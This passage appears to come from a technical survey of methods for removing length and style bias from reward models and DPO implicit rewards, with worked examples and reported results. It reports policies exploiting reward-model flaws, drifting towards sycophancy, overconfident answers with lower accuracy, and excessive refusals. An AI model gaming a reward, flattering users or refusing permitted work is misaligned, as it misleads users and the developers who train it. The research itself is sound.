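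A linear correlation can miss other kinds of dependence, for example a reward that favours medium-length answers over both short and long ones. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, use mutual information, which is zero only when two quantities are independent. Their method, DIR, maximises

I(preference; prompt and responses) − λ · I(preference; bias attribute),

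where I is mutual information, "preference" is the reward model's prediction of which response wins, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Neither term is practical to compute exactly. For the information about the responses, Li and colleagues use a lower bound that turns out to be the ordinary Bradley-Terry training objective. For the information about the attribute, they use an upper bound that depends on an auxiliary network. The network learns to predict the attribute, such as which response is longer, from the reward model's hidden states. The reward model then learns hidden states from which the network predicts a pair's own attribute no better than attributes taken from other pairs in the batch.

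Li and colleagues applied DIR to length, formatting and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts). They report that it outperformed earlier debiasing methods on benchmarks for reward models and for policies trained with those models. Those benchmarks don't measure how much of a policy's log-ratio still comes from style.

DIR can also remove too much information about length. If the longer response is better in 66% of pairs, a perfect judge's choices carry some of that information. Removing all of it would require choosing the longer response only half the time. ODIN has the same problem, because both methods reduce statistical dependence on length whether or not length caused people's choices.

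### Pairs that vary style and content separately

New training pairs can break the link between length and quality that both methods work around. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) generates responses that differ in length but keep the same content, for example by adding filler or cutting repetition. It also changes the content of responses at a fixed length, for example by removing details or substituting wrong ones.

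Kim and colleagues look for comparisons in which the reward model seems to have rewarded length. Suppose it scores a long answer A above a short answer B. They shorten A to the length of B while keeping A's meaning, which gives A′. If the reward model now scores B higher, its original ranking probably depended on length. When more than half of such comparisons reverse the ranking, they add pairs like (A′, B) to the training data with B as the winner. They also add pairs that train the reward model to score A above an equally long version with worse content.

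The relabelling relies on the reward model to rank answers correctly once their lengths match, although this is the model being corrected. If it also scores B higher for its formatting, the new label reinforces that preference. The edits may also affect quality, since repeating a sentence can make an answer worse for a reader. Even so, unlike the observational data, these pairs vary length without the usual changes in content. Kim and colleagues report less length bias and more concise policies.

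*RRM* (2024) addresses a wider set of features. It distinguishes signals that depend on the prompt, such as whether a response answers the question, from context-free artifacts such as length. The method adds constructed comparisons to the training data, including neutral pairs in which neither response should win. A reward model that gives points for an artifact alone will score some of these pairs unequally, and training corrects this. Unlike a length penalty, the method doesn't require developers to list every artifact in advance. *RRM* reports more accurate reward models and better policies.

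Sometimes length is part of what the user wants. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (ICLR 2026), Cai, Zhu and colleagues train models to distinguish preferences about content from explicit length requirements. Their response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model, Rc-BT, uses an augmented dataset to do this. They apply it to reward models as Rc-RM and to direct policy training as Rc-DPO, and report less length bias and better compliance with length instructions.

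A test of Rc-DPO could check whether the log-ratio favours brevity only when the prompt asks for it. The test would compare the log-ratios of a short and a long answer with the same content, with and without an instruction to be brief. The difference should be near zero without the instruction and favour the short answer with it. Shorter outputs alone would not be enough evidence, because the policy might have become brief on every prompt.

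Adding pairs in which the shorter response is preferred weakens the first training step's push towards longer responses. Adding neutral pairs with random labels does not change the direction of that step, but it affects training later.

### Why a tie acts only on style

Tie training makes neutral pairs out of responses to the same prompt. Moya and colleagues pair two equally good responses that differ in a spurious feature, choose the winner at random, and train on the pair with the ordinary DPO loss. Write d for the difference in spurious features and θ_s for the policy's weights on them. The core features are equal, so the implicit-reward gap, or margin, is m = βθ_s·d. Averaged over both possible winners, the loss is

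−½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

and its gradient with respect to θ_s, which Moya and colleagues derive in *Selective Tie Learning*, is

(β/2) tanh(m/2) d.

The gradient with respect to the core weights is zero, because changing them would not change the margin. The loss is lowest at m = 0, so training reduces any preference the policy has between the two responses. Once the policy stops favouring length, a tie has no effect, but a length penalty continues to push towards brevity.

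A tie also has no effect at the start, when every margin is zero. Tie training therefore doesn't change the direction of the policy's first step, but it restrains the spurious weight once that weight begins to grow. In the solved example with correlated features and unequal learning speeds, the weights at t = 1 without ties were 0.42 for length, which earned no reward, and 0.18 for accuracy. Adding an equal number of ties with the same typical difference in length reduces the weight on length to 0.21 and raises the weight on accuracy to 0.20. If the mean square difference in length is five times as large in the ties as in the ordinary pairs, the weights are 0.07 and 0.21. Both versions converge to the correct weights, zero for length and 1 for accuracy, but the log-ratio reflects the reward much more accurately during training when ties are included.

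Ties also help when the data would otherwise give a spurious feature lasting weight. In the linear approximation, and with spurious features that vary equally and independently, Moya and colleagues show that ties reduce its final size to at most

pλ / (pλ + (1 − p)σ²)

of what it would have been. Here p is the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, and λ and σ² are the mean square differences in each spurious feature in ordinary pairs and ties. With 25% ties and σ² five times λ, at most 37.5% of the weight remains. In simulations with a linear policy, the measured reductions matched this formula.

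The results also held for the language model that chose between hotels. After training with ties, it still chose correctly on 92% of new pairs like those in training. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 83% when irrelevant details no longer correlated with quality, and from 64% to 87% when the correlation was reversed. Brevity can't explain these gains, since the test measured whether the model chose the right hotel. The gains suggest that the model relied less on the planted details. However, a formula determined the correct choice, and the researchers knew which details were irrelevant.

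### Choosing ties by their margin

Training on most candidate ties changes a policy little because its margin between the two responses is already near zero. In their October 2026 work on selective tie learning, Moya and colleagues train a policy on ordinary comparisons, compute its margin on every candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest absolute margins. They then retrain from the original model on the ordinary comparisons and the selected ties.

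The margin is β times the difference between two log-ratios that ought to be equal, so it directly measures the error that matters when reading a reward from them. If the differences in the candidate ties follow a suitable normal distribution, a tie's expected benefit is proportional to m·tanh(m/2), where m is the margin, so a tie with a margin of 2 is about 76 times as useful as one with a margin of 0.2. This first-order result applies to ties with small weight in the training data. A method that needs more computation also uses gradients and the curvature of the loss to predict each tie's effect, but in most of the experiments it did little better than the margin.

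For the language-model tests, the researchers trained only small adapter matrices added to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. One task was again to choose between hotels. In the other, the safer of two responses was always correct, but they inserted emojis so that the emoji count usually predicted the right answer in training and the wrong one in testing.

| Task | 500 random ties | 500 largest-margin ties | Largest-margin ties needed to beat 750 random ones |
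|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% | 300 |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% | 500 |

The percentages are accuracies measured with the correlations reversed. Choosing by margin clearly reduces the number of ties needed, but the advantage shrinks as the selected set approaches the full pool. Testing a 1-billion-parameter model with planted features is also easier than working with ordinary preference data, where removing a feature may change the response's quality.

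Selection uses the first run's final checkpoint, so it favours ties that expose reliance on style at the end of that run. A feature that gained weight early and then lost it would produce small margins by then. Scoring the same ties at several checkpoints would reveal such features. The mean squared margin on held-out ties would measure how far style distorted the log-ratio at each checkpoint. Moya and colleagues already use this average to predict which ties will help in neural networks.

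The harder problem is knowing that two responses are equally good. In a LessWrong discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a commenter points out that a developer usually has only a careful judgment of quality. Ties based on that judgment can reduce the weight on features that fool a hasty reader, but they can't correct errors the careful judge also makes. A reply agrees. If the careful judge overrates long answers, a pair it calls a tie will tend to contain a longer, worse response and a shorter, better one, and training on it will teach the policy to treat them as equal.

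## Removing length and style from a log-ratio after training

Ties, penalties and new losses require a new training run. Someone who has only a finished policy and its reference policy can still compute log-ratios and try to remove the part that comes from length and style.

### Regression within each prompt

The obvious method is to sample several responses to each prompt, measure their length and formatting, and fit

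L_ij − L̄_i = γ·(f_ij − f̄_i) + e_ij.

Here L_ij is the log-ratio of response j to prompt i, f_ij lists its features (number of tokens, list items, bold phrases), and a bar marks the average over the responses to that prompt. Each slope in γ estimates how many nats the log-ratio differs by, on average, for one more unit of a feature. Subtracting the averages removes any constant specific to the prompt. This is necessary because, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, adding such constants to a reward can change an uncentred estimate of the reward's reliance on a feature.

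The residual e_ij is the part of the log-ratio that length and formatting don't predict. If it is positive, training raised the response's probability by more than its length and formatting predict, compared with the other answers to the same prompt. The residual is not necessarily the reward for content.

That reading fails when content and length are correlated. Suppose the log-ratio is 0.02 nats per token plus 1 nat for a correct answer, and that every correct answer has 300 tokens and every wrong one 200. Correct answers then have a log-ratio of 0.02 × 300 + 1 = 7 nats and wrong ones 0.02 × 200 = 4 nats. A regression on length alone has a slope of 3/100 = 0.03 nats per token, which includes the whole effect of correctness. The residuals are therefore all zero, even though the policy favours correct answers.

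Some variation in length among equally correct answers helps. The table assumes that half the answers are correct and that the averages stay at 300 and 200 tokens.

| Standard deviation of length among equally correct answers | Estimated slope (nats per token) | Gap between correct and wrong answers in the residual |
|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 0.030 | 0 |
| 50 tokens | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| 100 tokens | 0.022 | 0.8 |

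The residual keeps a fraction 1 − ρ² of the true gap, where ρ is the correlation between correctness and length. It therefore understates the policy's preference for correct answers but does not reverse it on the responses used for the fit. The correction can reverse the preference on other responses. For a correct answer of 400 tokens and a wrong one of 200, the log-ratio gap is 5 nats and a slope of 0.03 subtracts 6, so the wrong answer has the higher residual.

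Adding correctness to the regression solves the problem if length varies among equally correct answers, since the fit can then recover both coefficients, 0.02 and 1. But someone must label the answers and know in advance that correctness is the content that matters. A researcher trying to discover an unknown reward has no complete list of content features. Adding more style features makes the problem worse if they also correlate with quality, because the regression then removes more of the quality signal.

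### Calibrating scores by their average at each length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, developed a more flexible version of this correction. They treat a reward model's score as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on the response's length in characters. To estimate the bias at a given length, they look at the scores of responses of about that length. The calibrated gap between two responses is

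original gap − (expected score at the first length − expected score at the second length).

The simplest version averages the scores of all responses whose lengths are within a fixed distance of a given length. The main version uses locally weighted regression, which fits a separate line around each length and gives nearby responses more weight. It then refits the lines with less weight on responses whose scores lie far from the fitted curve. Unlike a single slope, the curve can follow a bias that levels off for long answers. The method needs no training, and a few hundred scored responses are enough for a useful estimate.

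Huang and colleagues assume that the average gap in true reward between two responses is zero, whatever their lengths. In the arithmetic example that gap is 1 nat, so the calibration is wrong to subtract all 3 nats. The method also pools responses to different prompts, so when it is applied to log-ratios, the prompt-specific constants can distort the curve.

On RewardBench, which tests whether a model scores the better of two responses higher, the regression version raised the scores of 33 ordinary reward models by an average of 2.9 points. Huang and colleagues also applied it to 46 policies trained with DPO, using the policies' log-ratios as rewards, and scores rose by about 1.6 points on average. These data were noisier because some reference policies were unavailable. The simpler averaging version sometimes failed badly. It cut the score of one DPO policy, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, from 71.5 to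 49.9, which is no better than guessing.

These gains are weak evidence that calibration recovers the true reward, because RewardBench favours short answers. A rule that always picks the shorter response is right 60% of the time overall and 90% of the time on one of the benchmark's four parts, so weakening any preference for length will tend to raise the score. Huang and colleagues tried multiplying the estimated bias by a constant before subtracting it. The average result was best at 1.4, which more than removes the correlation and favours shorter responses. In the arithmetic example the right constant would be ⅔, since 2 of the 3 nats come from length, but we know this only because we wrote down the log-ratio ourselves.

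The same method works on formatting. Correcting for the number of headings, list items and bold phrases raised RewardBench scores by 1.9 points on average. Correcting for length and formatting together raised them by 2.6 points, less than correcting for length alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that the two features may be correlated, which their method doesn't address.

Huang and colleagues also used calibrated scores from two ordinary reward models to choose training pairs for DPO. Compared with the original scores, the calibrated ones raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from about 41% to 51% for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and from about 63% to 70% for Gemma 2 9B. Answers became 15% to 24% shorter. This shows that calibration can improve the training signal, but they tested the scores only against benchmark labels, rankings or a judge's choices. They never trained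 a policy on a known reward and checked whether calibration recovered it from the log-ratio.

### A length-regularised implicit reward

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, apply a correction directly to log-ratios. (They are a different group from the one behind ODIN.) Their method, DICE, uses a DPO policy to judge its own answers and then trains it further on those judgments. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and DICE scores each one by

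β × log-ratio − α × length in characters.

The answers with the highest and lowest scores become the chosen and rejected responses for another round of DPO. DICE sets α by searching for the value at which chosen and rejected responses have the same average length. Without the correction, the responses chosen using Zephyr 7B's implicit reward were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. At α = 0.023, they were 21 characters shorter on average.

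This search gives the same correction as the within-prompt regression if the log-ratio and length are jointly normal among the answers to a prompt, with the same spread for every prompt. The best and worst answers then have equal average lengths only when the score is uncorrelated with length, which happens when α is β times the regression slope. DICE's correction can therefore remove quality along with length, as the regression does. In the arithmetic example, α/β would be 0.03 and correct answers would lose their whole advantage.

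The correction was nonetheless a better training signal than the raw implicit reward. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 results for Zephyr after one round of training on pairs that DICE generated. Before that round, the model's length-controlled win rate was 12.7%.

| α | Length-controlled win rate | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3% | 2,570 |
| 0.023 | 18.9% | 2,109 |
| 0.046 | 14.4% | 876 |

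Doubling the correction shortened answers drastically and lost most of the gain, so brevity alone doesn't explain the improvement. With some of the original comparisons mixed in, two rounds raised the win rate to 20.7% for Zephyr and from 18.2% to 27.6% for a Llama 3 8B model. A third round lowered these to 14.0% and 20.6%.

Chen and colleagues also compared the implicit reward with GPT-4o's choices on 500 pairs of the policy's own answers. The implicit reward matched GPT-4o's choice 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same comparisons and 65.6% for one trained on far more. The pairs came from the dataset built with DICE, so if they were the best and worst answers by the implicit reward, the test favoured that reward by including only pairs whose scores clearly differed. GPT-4o's choices are also only another judge's opinion, and, as with post-hoc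 calibration, the researchers did not test whether the corrected score matched a known reward.

### Matched pairs

To separate length from correctness, we need pairs of responses that differ in one but not the other. Sampling rarely produces such pairs, but a person or another model can make them by rewriting a response to change only its form. The difference between the log-ratios of the original and the rewrite then measures how much the policy relies on form, since the effect of the content and the prompt's constant cancel.

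In the arithmetic example, padding the correct answer from 300 tokens to 400 raises its log-ratio from 7 to 9, which gives the true value of 0.02 nats per added token. Subtracting 0.02 per token from every response's log-ratio leaves 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, values the regression failed to recover.

The average difference over many such pairs gives the direction of the effect, for example towards longer answers. But if a policy favours lists in some answers and avoids them in others, the differences can cancel in the average. A mean square avoids this:

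mean squared margin = average of [β × (log-ratio of original − log-ratio of rewrite)]².

Moya and colleagues call this quantity counterfactual energy and report it for their language-model tasks. Their matched pairs are nearly ideal. In the hotel task, they replace seven irrelevant details in a profile with those of another hotel. In the emoji task, they delete the emojis they had inserted, which restores the original text exactly. They used β = 0.1, so taking the square root of a reported value and dividing by 0.1 gives a typical difference in log-ratio.

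| Task | Training data | Mean squared margin | Typical difference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | Ordinary comparisons | 27.4 | 52 |
| Hotels | Comparisons and 2,000 ties | 0.5 | 7 |
| Emojis | Ordinary comparisons | 20.7 | 45 |
| Emojis | Comparisons and 2,000 ties | 0.7 | 8 |

These are large effects. A margin of 5.2, typical of the hotel policy without ties, would mean people choose one of two equally good hotels over the other more than 99% of the time.

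The mean squared margin depends on the overall scale of the log-ratio, so it can't by itself measure what share of the log-ratio is due to form. When Moya and colleagues continued training the finished hotel policy with all the ties, its accuracy on pairs whose irrelevant details carried no information rose from 73% to 87%, but its mean squared margin also rose, from 27.4 to 32.8. One plausible explanation is that the margins due to price and distance grew even more. In another test, Qwen3-4B had a lower mean squared margin than the smaller Llama model (22.2 against 27.4) but did worse when the correlations were reversed (12.7% against 30.5%), though the Qwen figures come from a single run. Dividing by the mean squared margin between responses that differ in content would make such comparisons fairer.

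### What imperfect rewrites do

Rewriting an answer to make it longer also changes its wording, which affects the log-ratio too. Suppose the extra length adds 2 nats and the new wording adds zero-mean random noise with a standard deviation of 3 nats. The mean squared change in the log-ratio is then 2² + 3² = 13, of which only 4 is due to length. Paraphrases that keep the length and layout would have a mean squared change of about 9, and subtracting this leaves the 4 due to length. With enough pairs, the average change is still close to 2 nats because the noise cancels.

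Changes in quality are harder to remove. If padding also makes the answer slightly worse, and this lowers the policy's log-ratio by 0.5 nats, the difference shrinks from 2 nats to 1.5 and its square from 4 to 2.25. The test then understates the policy's reliance on length. If the longer version adds a useful example, the test overstates it. Adding more pairs corrects neither error, so someone has to check that the rewrites preserve quality. Moya and colleagues name this as one of the obstacles to applying their tests to natural preference data.

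The choice of rewriter also matters, because if the policy wrote the original and another model wrote the rewrite, the difference includes any change training made to the policy's own style. Having the same model write both versions, one longer and one of the original length, removes much of this effect. The neutral pairs in *RRM* can't replace these rewrites, because some of them combine two responses written for other prompts. Moya and colleagues note that such responses generally differ in content as well as form.

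### Comparing checkpoints

Matched pairs let us measure how much weight a policy puts on length, but not whether that weight was still changing when training ended. If the developer saved several checkpoints, we can measure each feature's weight at every one and see which weights had levelled off and which were still growing.

In the solved example, length and accuracy have equal rewards, but their learning speeds are 4 and 0.25. The weight on length is 0.98 at t = 1 and 1.00 at t = 2 and t = 3, while the weight on accuracy is 0.22, 0.39 and 0.53. The last checkpoint alone would suggest that length mattered about twice as much as accuracy. Comparing all three shows that accuracy is still catching up and lets us estimate its final weight. The increase from t = 2 to t = 3 is 0.78 times the increase from t = 1 to t = 2. If every later increase shrinks by the same factor, the remaining ones add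 up to 0.47, which gives the correct final weight of 1.00.

This extrapolation is sensitive to measurement error. If the middle value is too high by 0.01, the predicted final weight falls to 0.79, and if it is too low by 0.01, the prediction rises to 1.68. More checkpoints would help, but only if the curve has this shape.

A weight can also look settled before it reaches its final value. In the example where length earns no reward but has a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy, the weight on length stays at about 0.19 between t = 0.9 and t = 1.3 because it is near its peak, then later falls to zero. Many training runs, including the language-model runs of Moya and colleagues, reduce the learning rate towards zero by the end, which makes every weight level off whether or not it has reached its final value. Plotting the weights against the sum of the learning rates so far, instead of the number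 of steps, corrects for this in the simple model.

Methods that train in rounds also require adding the log-ratios from all the rounds to measure the change since the original reference policy. DICE, for example, makes the latest policy the new reference policy at the start of each round, so a log-ratio from the second round measures only what changed in that round.

Moya and colleagues recorded weights throughout their earlier simulations, and Rafailov and colleagues measured length R² at several checkpoints, but neither group extrapolated the curves to estimate a reward. No other work described here tested the idea either. A first test should use a policy trained on a known reward.

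### Why one policy can't reveal the cause

Suppose we have measured a policy's log-ratio perfectly, and it is 0.02 nats per token plus 1 nat for a correct answer. With β = 0.1, at least three different training histories could have produced this log-ratio.

The policy may have reached the optimum for a reward of 0.002 per token and 0.1 for correctness, so that a correct answer adds as much reward as 50 extra tokens. Or the reward for correctness may have been 1, as much as 500 extra tokens, and training stopped when the weight on length had reached its final value but the weight on correctness had reached only a tenth of its final value. Or people may have cared only about correctness, and DPO learned to favour length because the chosen responses in the data came from a wordier model.

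The policy assigns any given response the same probability in all three cases. Regression, calibration and matched pairs would therefore give the same results in all three, and no other analysis of the policy's log-ratios could tell the cases apart. Subtracting the length effect would be right in the third case, but in the first it would remove part of the reward.

Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the final policy, such as earlier checkpoints, the reward model or the training comparisons. Even the comparisons may not be enough. Lamparth and colleagues stress that many different rewards can explain the same preferences, however many comparisons people make.

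## When removing one feature shifts reliance to another

Correcting a reward for length can change other features of a policy's answers that tend to accompany length. A model penalized for long answers may, for example, drop its hedges and so sound more confident. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where a correction removes a reward's dependence on one surface feature, but training on the corrected reward shifts the policy along another. They argue that the usual tests of a correction cannot detect this.

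### Measuring and removing reliance

Take a list of features φ, such as length and expressed confidence, and a fixed test set of prompts and responses. The linear reliance of a reward r on these features is

g = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φr],

where E is the average over the test set. The entries of g are the coefficients from regressing the reward on all the listed features at once, without a constant term. The correction for feature i subtracts that feature's contribution:

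corrected reward = r − g_i φ_i.

On the test set, the corrected reward has no linear reliance on feature i, and its reliance on the other listed features stays the same. Neither is guaranteed on other responses. Suppose a reward rises by 0.01 per token up to 200 tokens and then levels off. If every test response is shorter than 200 tokens, the correction subtracts 0.01 per token at all lengths. A 400-token answer then scores 2 points less than an equally good 200-token one, so the correction creates a bias towards brevity.

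Whether a correction helps can depend on the test set. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' simulations, where the reward contained a squared length term, the same correction lowered the true reward on one test set and raised it on another that differed only in average length.

### Five possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the KL-regularised optimum for the original reward with the optimum for the corrected reward, keeping β and the reference policy the same. They look at how the average true reward and the averages of the other spurious features change. A feature is spurious here if it makes no difference to the true reward once the other features are known.

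| Average true reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

Some of these labels can mislead. "No effect" includes a correction that only shortens answers, even though a developer who wanted shorter answers would call that a success. "Substitution" covers a fall in the other feature as well as a rise. The scheme also uses only averages, so it would not detect a correction that made half of the answers more confident and the other half less confident by the same amount.

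### Why a fixed test set can't tell them apart

Lamparth and colleagues' Theorem 3.9 shows that the same correction can give identical results on a fixed test set and still lead to success, contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, depending on the reference policy. This holds for any score computed from the test set, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response.

Suppose a reward gives equal weight to length, confidence and accuracy, each measured in standard deviations, but only accuracy matters. In the test set, the three features are uncorrelated and normally distributed. Subtracting length raises the share of pairs that the reward ranks correctly from 70% to 75%, so the correction looks like an improvement.

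We now train on the reward with β = 1. If the features are jointly normal in the reference policy's responses, removing length from the reward subtracts each other feature's correlation with length from that feature's average. In the table, we assume that confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
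|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Substitution (harmful) |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

The test set gives the same 75% in every case because it contains no information about these correlations in the reference policy's responses. The example follows the construction in Lamparth and colleagues' proof, except that their correlation between length and the other spurious feature is positive. In their version, removing length lowers the other feature, which their definition still counts as substitution.

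By Theorem 3.10, an evaluator can determine the outcome if they also have samples from the policies trained with and without the correction, and know their true rewards and which features are spurious. This is nearly true by definition, since the outcomes are defined by averages over those samples. The theorem is useful in practice as a list of what to measure, and it can rule out substitution only among the features on that list.

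The impossibility result depends on the test responses coming from a different distribution than the reference policy's. If they come from the reference policy and β is known, an evaluator can weight each response by exp(r/β) to estimate the averages under the optimal policy without training it. The estimate becomes unreliable when the optimal policy assigns high probability to responses that the reference policy rarely generates.

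Fixed test sets can still be informative. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models and compared their accuracy on RewardBench with the quality of the policies trained on them. The rank correlation was 0.75 when the reward model picked the best of several answers and 0.61 with PPO. A better test score made a better policy more likely, but didn't guarantee one.

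### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in a GRPO experiment. They trained small adapter matrices added to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, using an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They subtracted λ points per 100 tokens from each score, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting four times for 600 steps, with β = 0.02.

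They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with open-ended answers. The models also stated the probability that each of their TriviaQA answers was right. AUROC here measures how well these probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones.

| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
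| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

With the penalty set to λ = 8, the policy wrote shorter answers, stated more confidence and got fewer TriviaQA questions right. MMLU accuracy hardly changed, so the model had not become worse at everything. Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy close to the starting model's, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes.

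Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution, with confidence replacing length. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without the penalty and by 0.43 with λ = 8, but about four fifths of that increase came from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 is 0.29 to 0.52.

The harm was clear only when the penalty made answers shorter than the starting model's. At λ = 4, answers were about as long as the starting model's, and the fall in accuracy was within the margin of error. The experiment is therefore better evidence against rewarding brevity than against removing a preference for length.

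It is also unclear why accuracy fell. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the reward model gives higher scores to confident wording and that the penalty discourages hedges, but they did not test whether the reward model scored these policies' more confident answers higher. They also did not count refusals, which would presumably lower TriviaQA accuracy, though they consider an increase unlikely. However, *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that policies trained with PPO and a length penalty still got worse late in training, and examples of their answers showed excessive refusals. More refusals would also be a shift to another feature, but towards caution instead of confidence.

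The reward model had other flaws that training could exploit. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) tested the same Skywork model on rewritten answers of similar length. The model favoured 10 of 17 candidate attributes that a judge model disfavoured, including triple spaces between words and invented supporting details. The paper did not test expressed confidence.

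### Which way would other features move?

The direction of any shift depends on which features occur together in the training responses. For sycophancy, the evidence is mixed. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than other answers, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty might therefore make a policy more sycophantic on such prompts.

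*Adversarial Reward Auditing* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite association. A policy trained to exploit a reward model's preference for either verbosity or sycophancy also showed more of the other. Penalising length might therefore reduce sycophancy, but in the GRPO experiment the length penalty had no significant effect on how often the model changed its answer when a user questioned it.

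### Two published corrections under selection

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two existing length corrections on the five reward models from their comparison of pooled and within-prompt correlations. The calibration by Huang and colleagues subtracts the average score at each length. The method from *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's hidden states.

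Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, and each reward model picked the best one before and after correction. The table gives the average correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt, and the length-controlled win rate of the corrected model's picks against the uncorrected model's.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, calibration | Correlation, direction removed | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction removed |
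|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa v3 large | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B RM-RB2 | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration reduced the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and three models went from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. Because calibration pools prompts, it can subtract too much within a single prompt. On grade-school maths problems, however, it left all five models favouring longer answers, and Llama 3.1 8B RM-RB2's share of correct picks fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

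Removing the direction worked better than the pooled calibration on AlpacaEval for four of the five models. On the maths problems, it raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4% but changed the other models' accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Fein and colleagues estimate the direction from long and short answers to the same prompt, which may explain part of its advantage. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers. The tests ran the calibration at only one setting, although Huang and colleagues let users adjust its strength.

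These tests show that a correction can pass a pooled test and still make selection worse. They don't show that reliance shifted to another feature, because the researchers measured no feature other than length. Picking the best of 64 answers is also only a rough stand-in for training a policy.

### Evidence missing from 30 methods

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing reward biases and found that none reported enough to establish success by their definition. Five works had at least one setting in which their measure of true reward fell, though for two of these the evidence is the re-test just described. Twelve reported improvement in a trained policy or in selected answers but did not track a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen did not measure how the correction affected the true reward of a policy's answers.

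The methods may still have succeeded, since a higher win rate can be a real gain even if another feature changed too. The missing measurements could confirm success or reveal substitution. But none of the surveyed works measured the confidence of a policy's answers, even though length corrections seem likely to affect it.

### Correcting a log-ratio for length alone

The same argument applies to implicit rewards. Every policy is the KL-regularised optimum for its own implicit reward, so subtracting a length term from that reward defines a new policy, proportional to π_ref · exp(corrected implicit reward/β). Lamparth and colleagues prove that if a fixed test set's scores don't depend on the constant for each prompt, the test set can't show which outcome this new policy represents. The proof requires the ratio π/π_ref to stay within fixed bounds, which may fail if the policy collapses onto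 a few responses.

This proof applies only to corrections of an existing implicit reward, so it does not cover methods that change the DPO loss or its data, such as Park and colleagues' length penalty. An evaluator can still classify the outcomes of these methods by comparing the policies trained with and without the change.

In the earlier arithmetic example, a regression on length alone removed credit for correctness. Such a regression can also leave part of the length effect in place. Suppose the log-ratio equals length plus confidence, both with unit variance, and their correlation in the sampled responses is −0.5. A regression on length alone has a slope of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Subtracting it leaves

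0.5 × length + confidence,

which is uncorrelated with length in those responses. Yet between two equally confident answers, the longer one still scores higher, and confidence keeps its full weight.

### Substitution before the optimum

The theorems compare fully optimised policies. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each feature's weight in the optimal policy's log-ratio is its weight in the reward divided by β, so removing length from the reward doesn't change the log-ratio's weight on confidence. Answers may still become more confident, as in the table of outcomes, but only because the policy no longer favours long answers, which tended to be less confident.

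Removing one feature can increase reliance on the others if training rescales the reward. With three uncorrelated features, each with unit variance and a weight of 1, removing one reduces the reward's standard deviation from √3 to √2. Restoring the original standard deviation multiplies the remaining weights by √(3/2), an increase of about 22%. GRPO can have a similar effect because it divides by the group's standard deviation.

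Before training reaches the optimum, the weight on confidence can increase even without rescaling. The training equation from the solved example, dθ/dt = Σ(w − βθ), gives the following weights for β = 1, equal encoding strengths and a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence.

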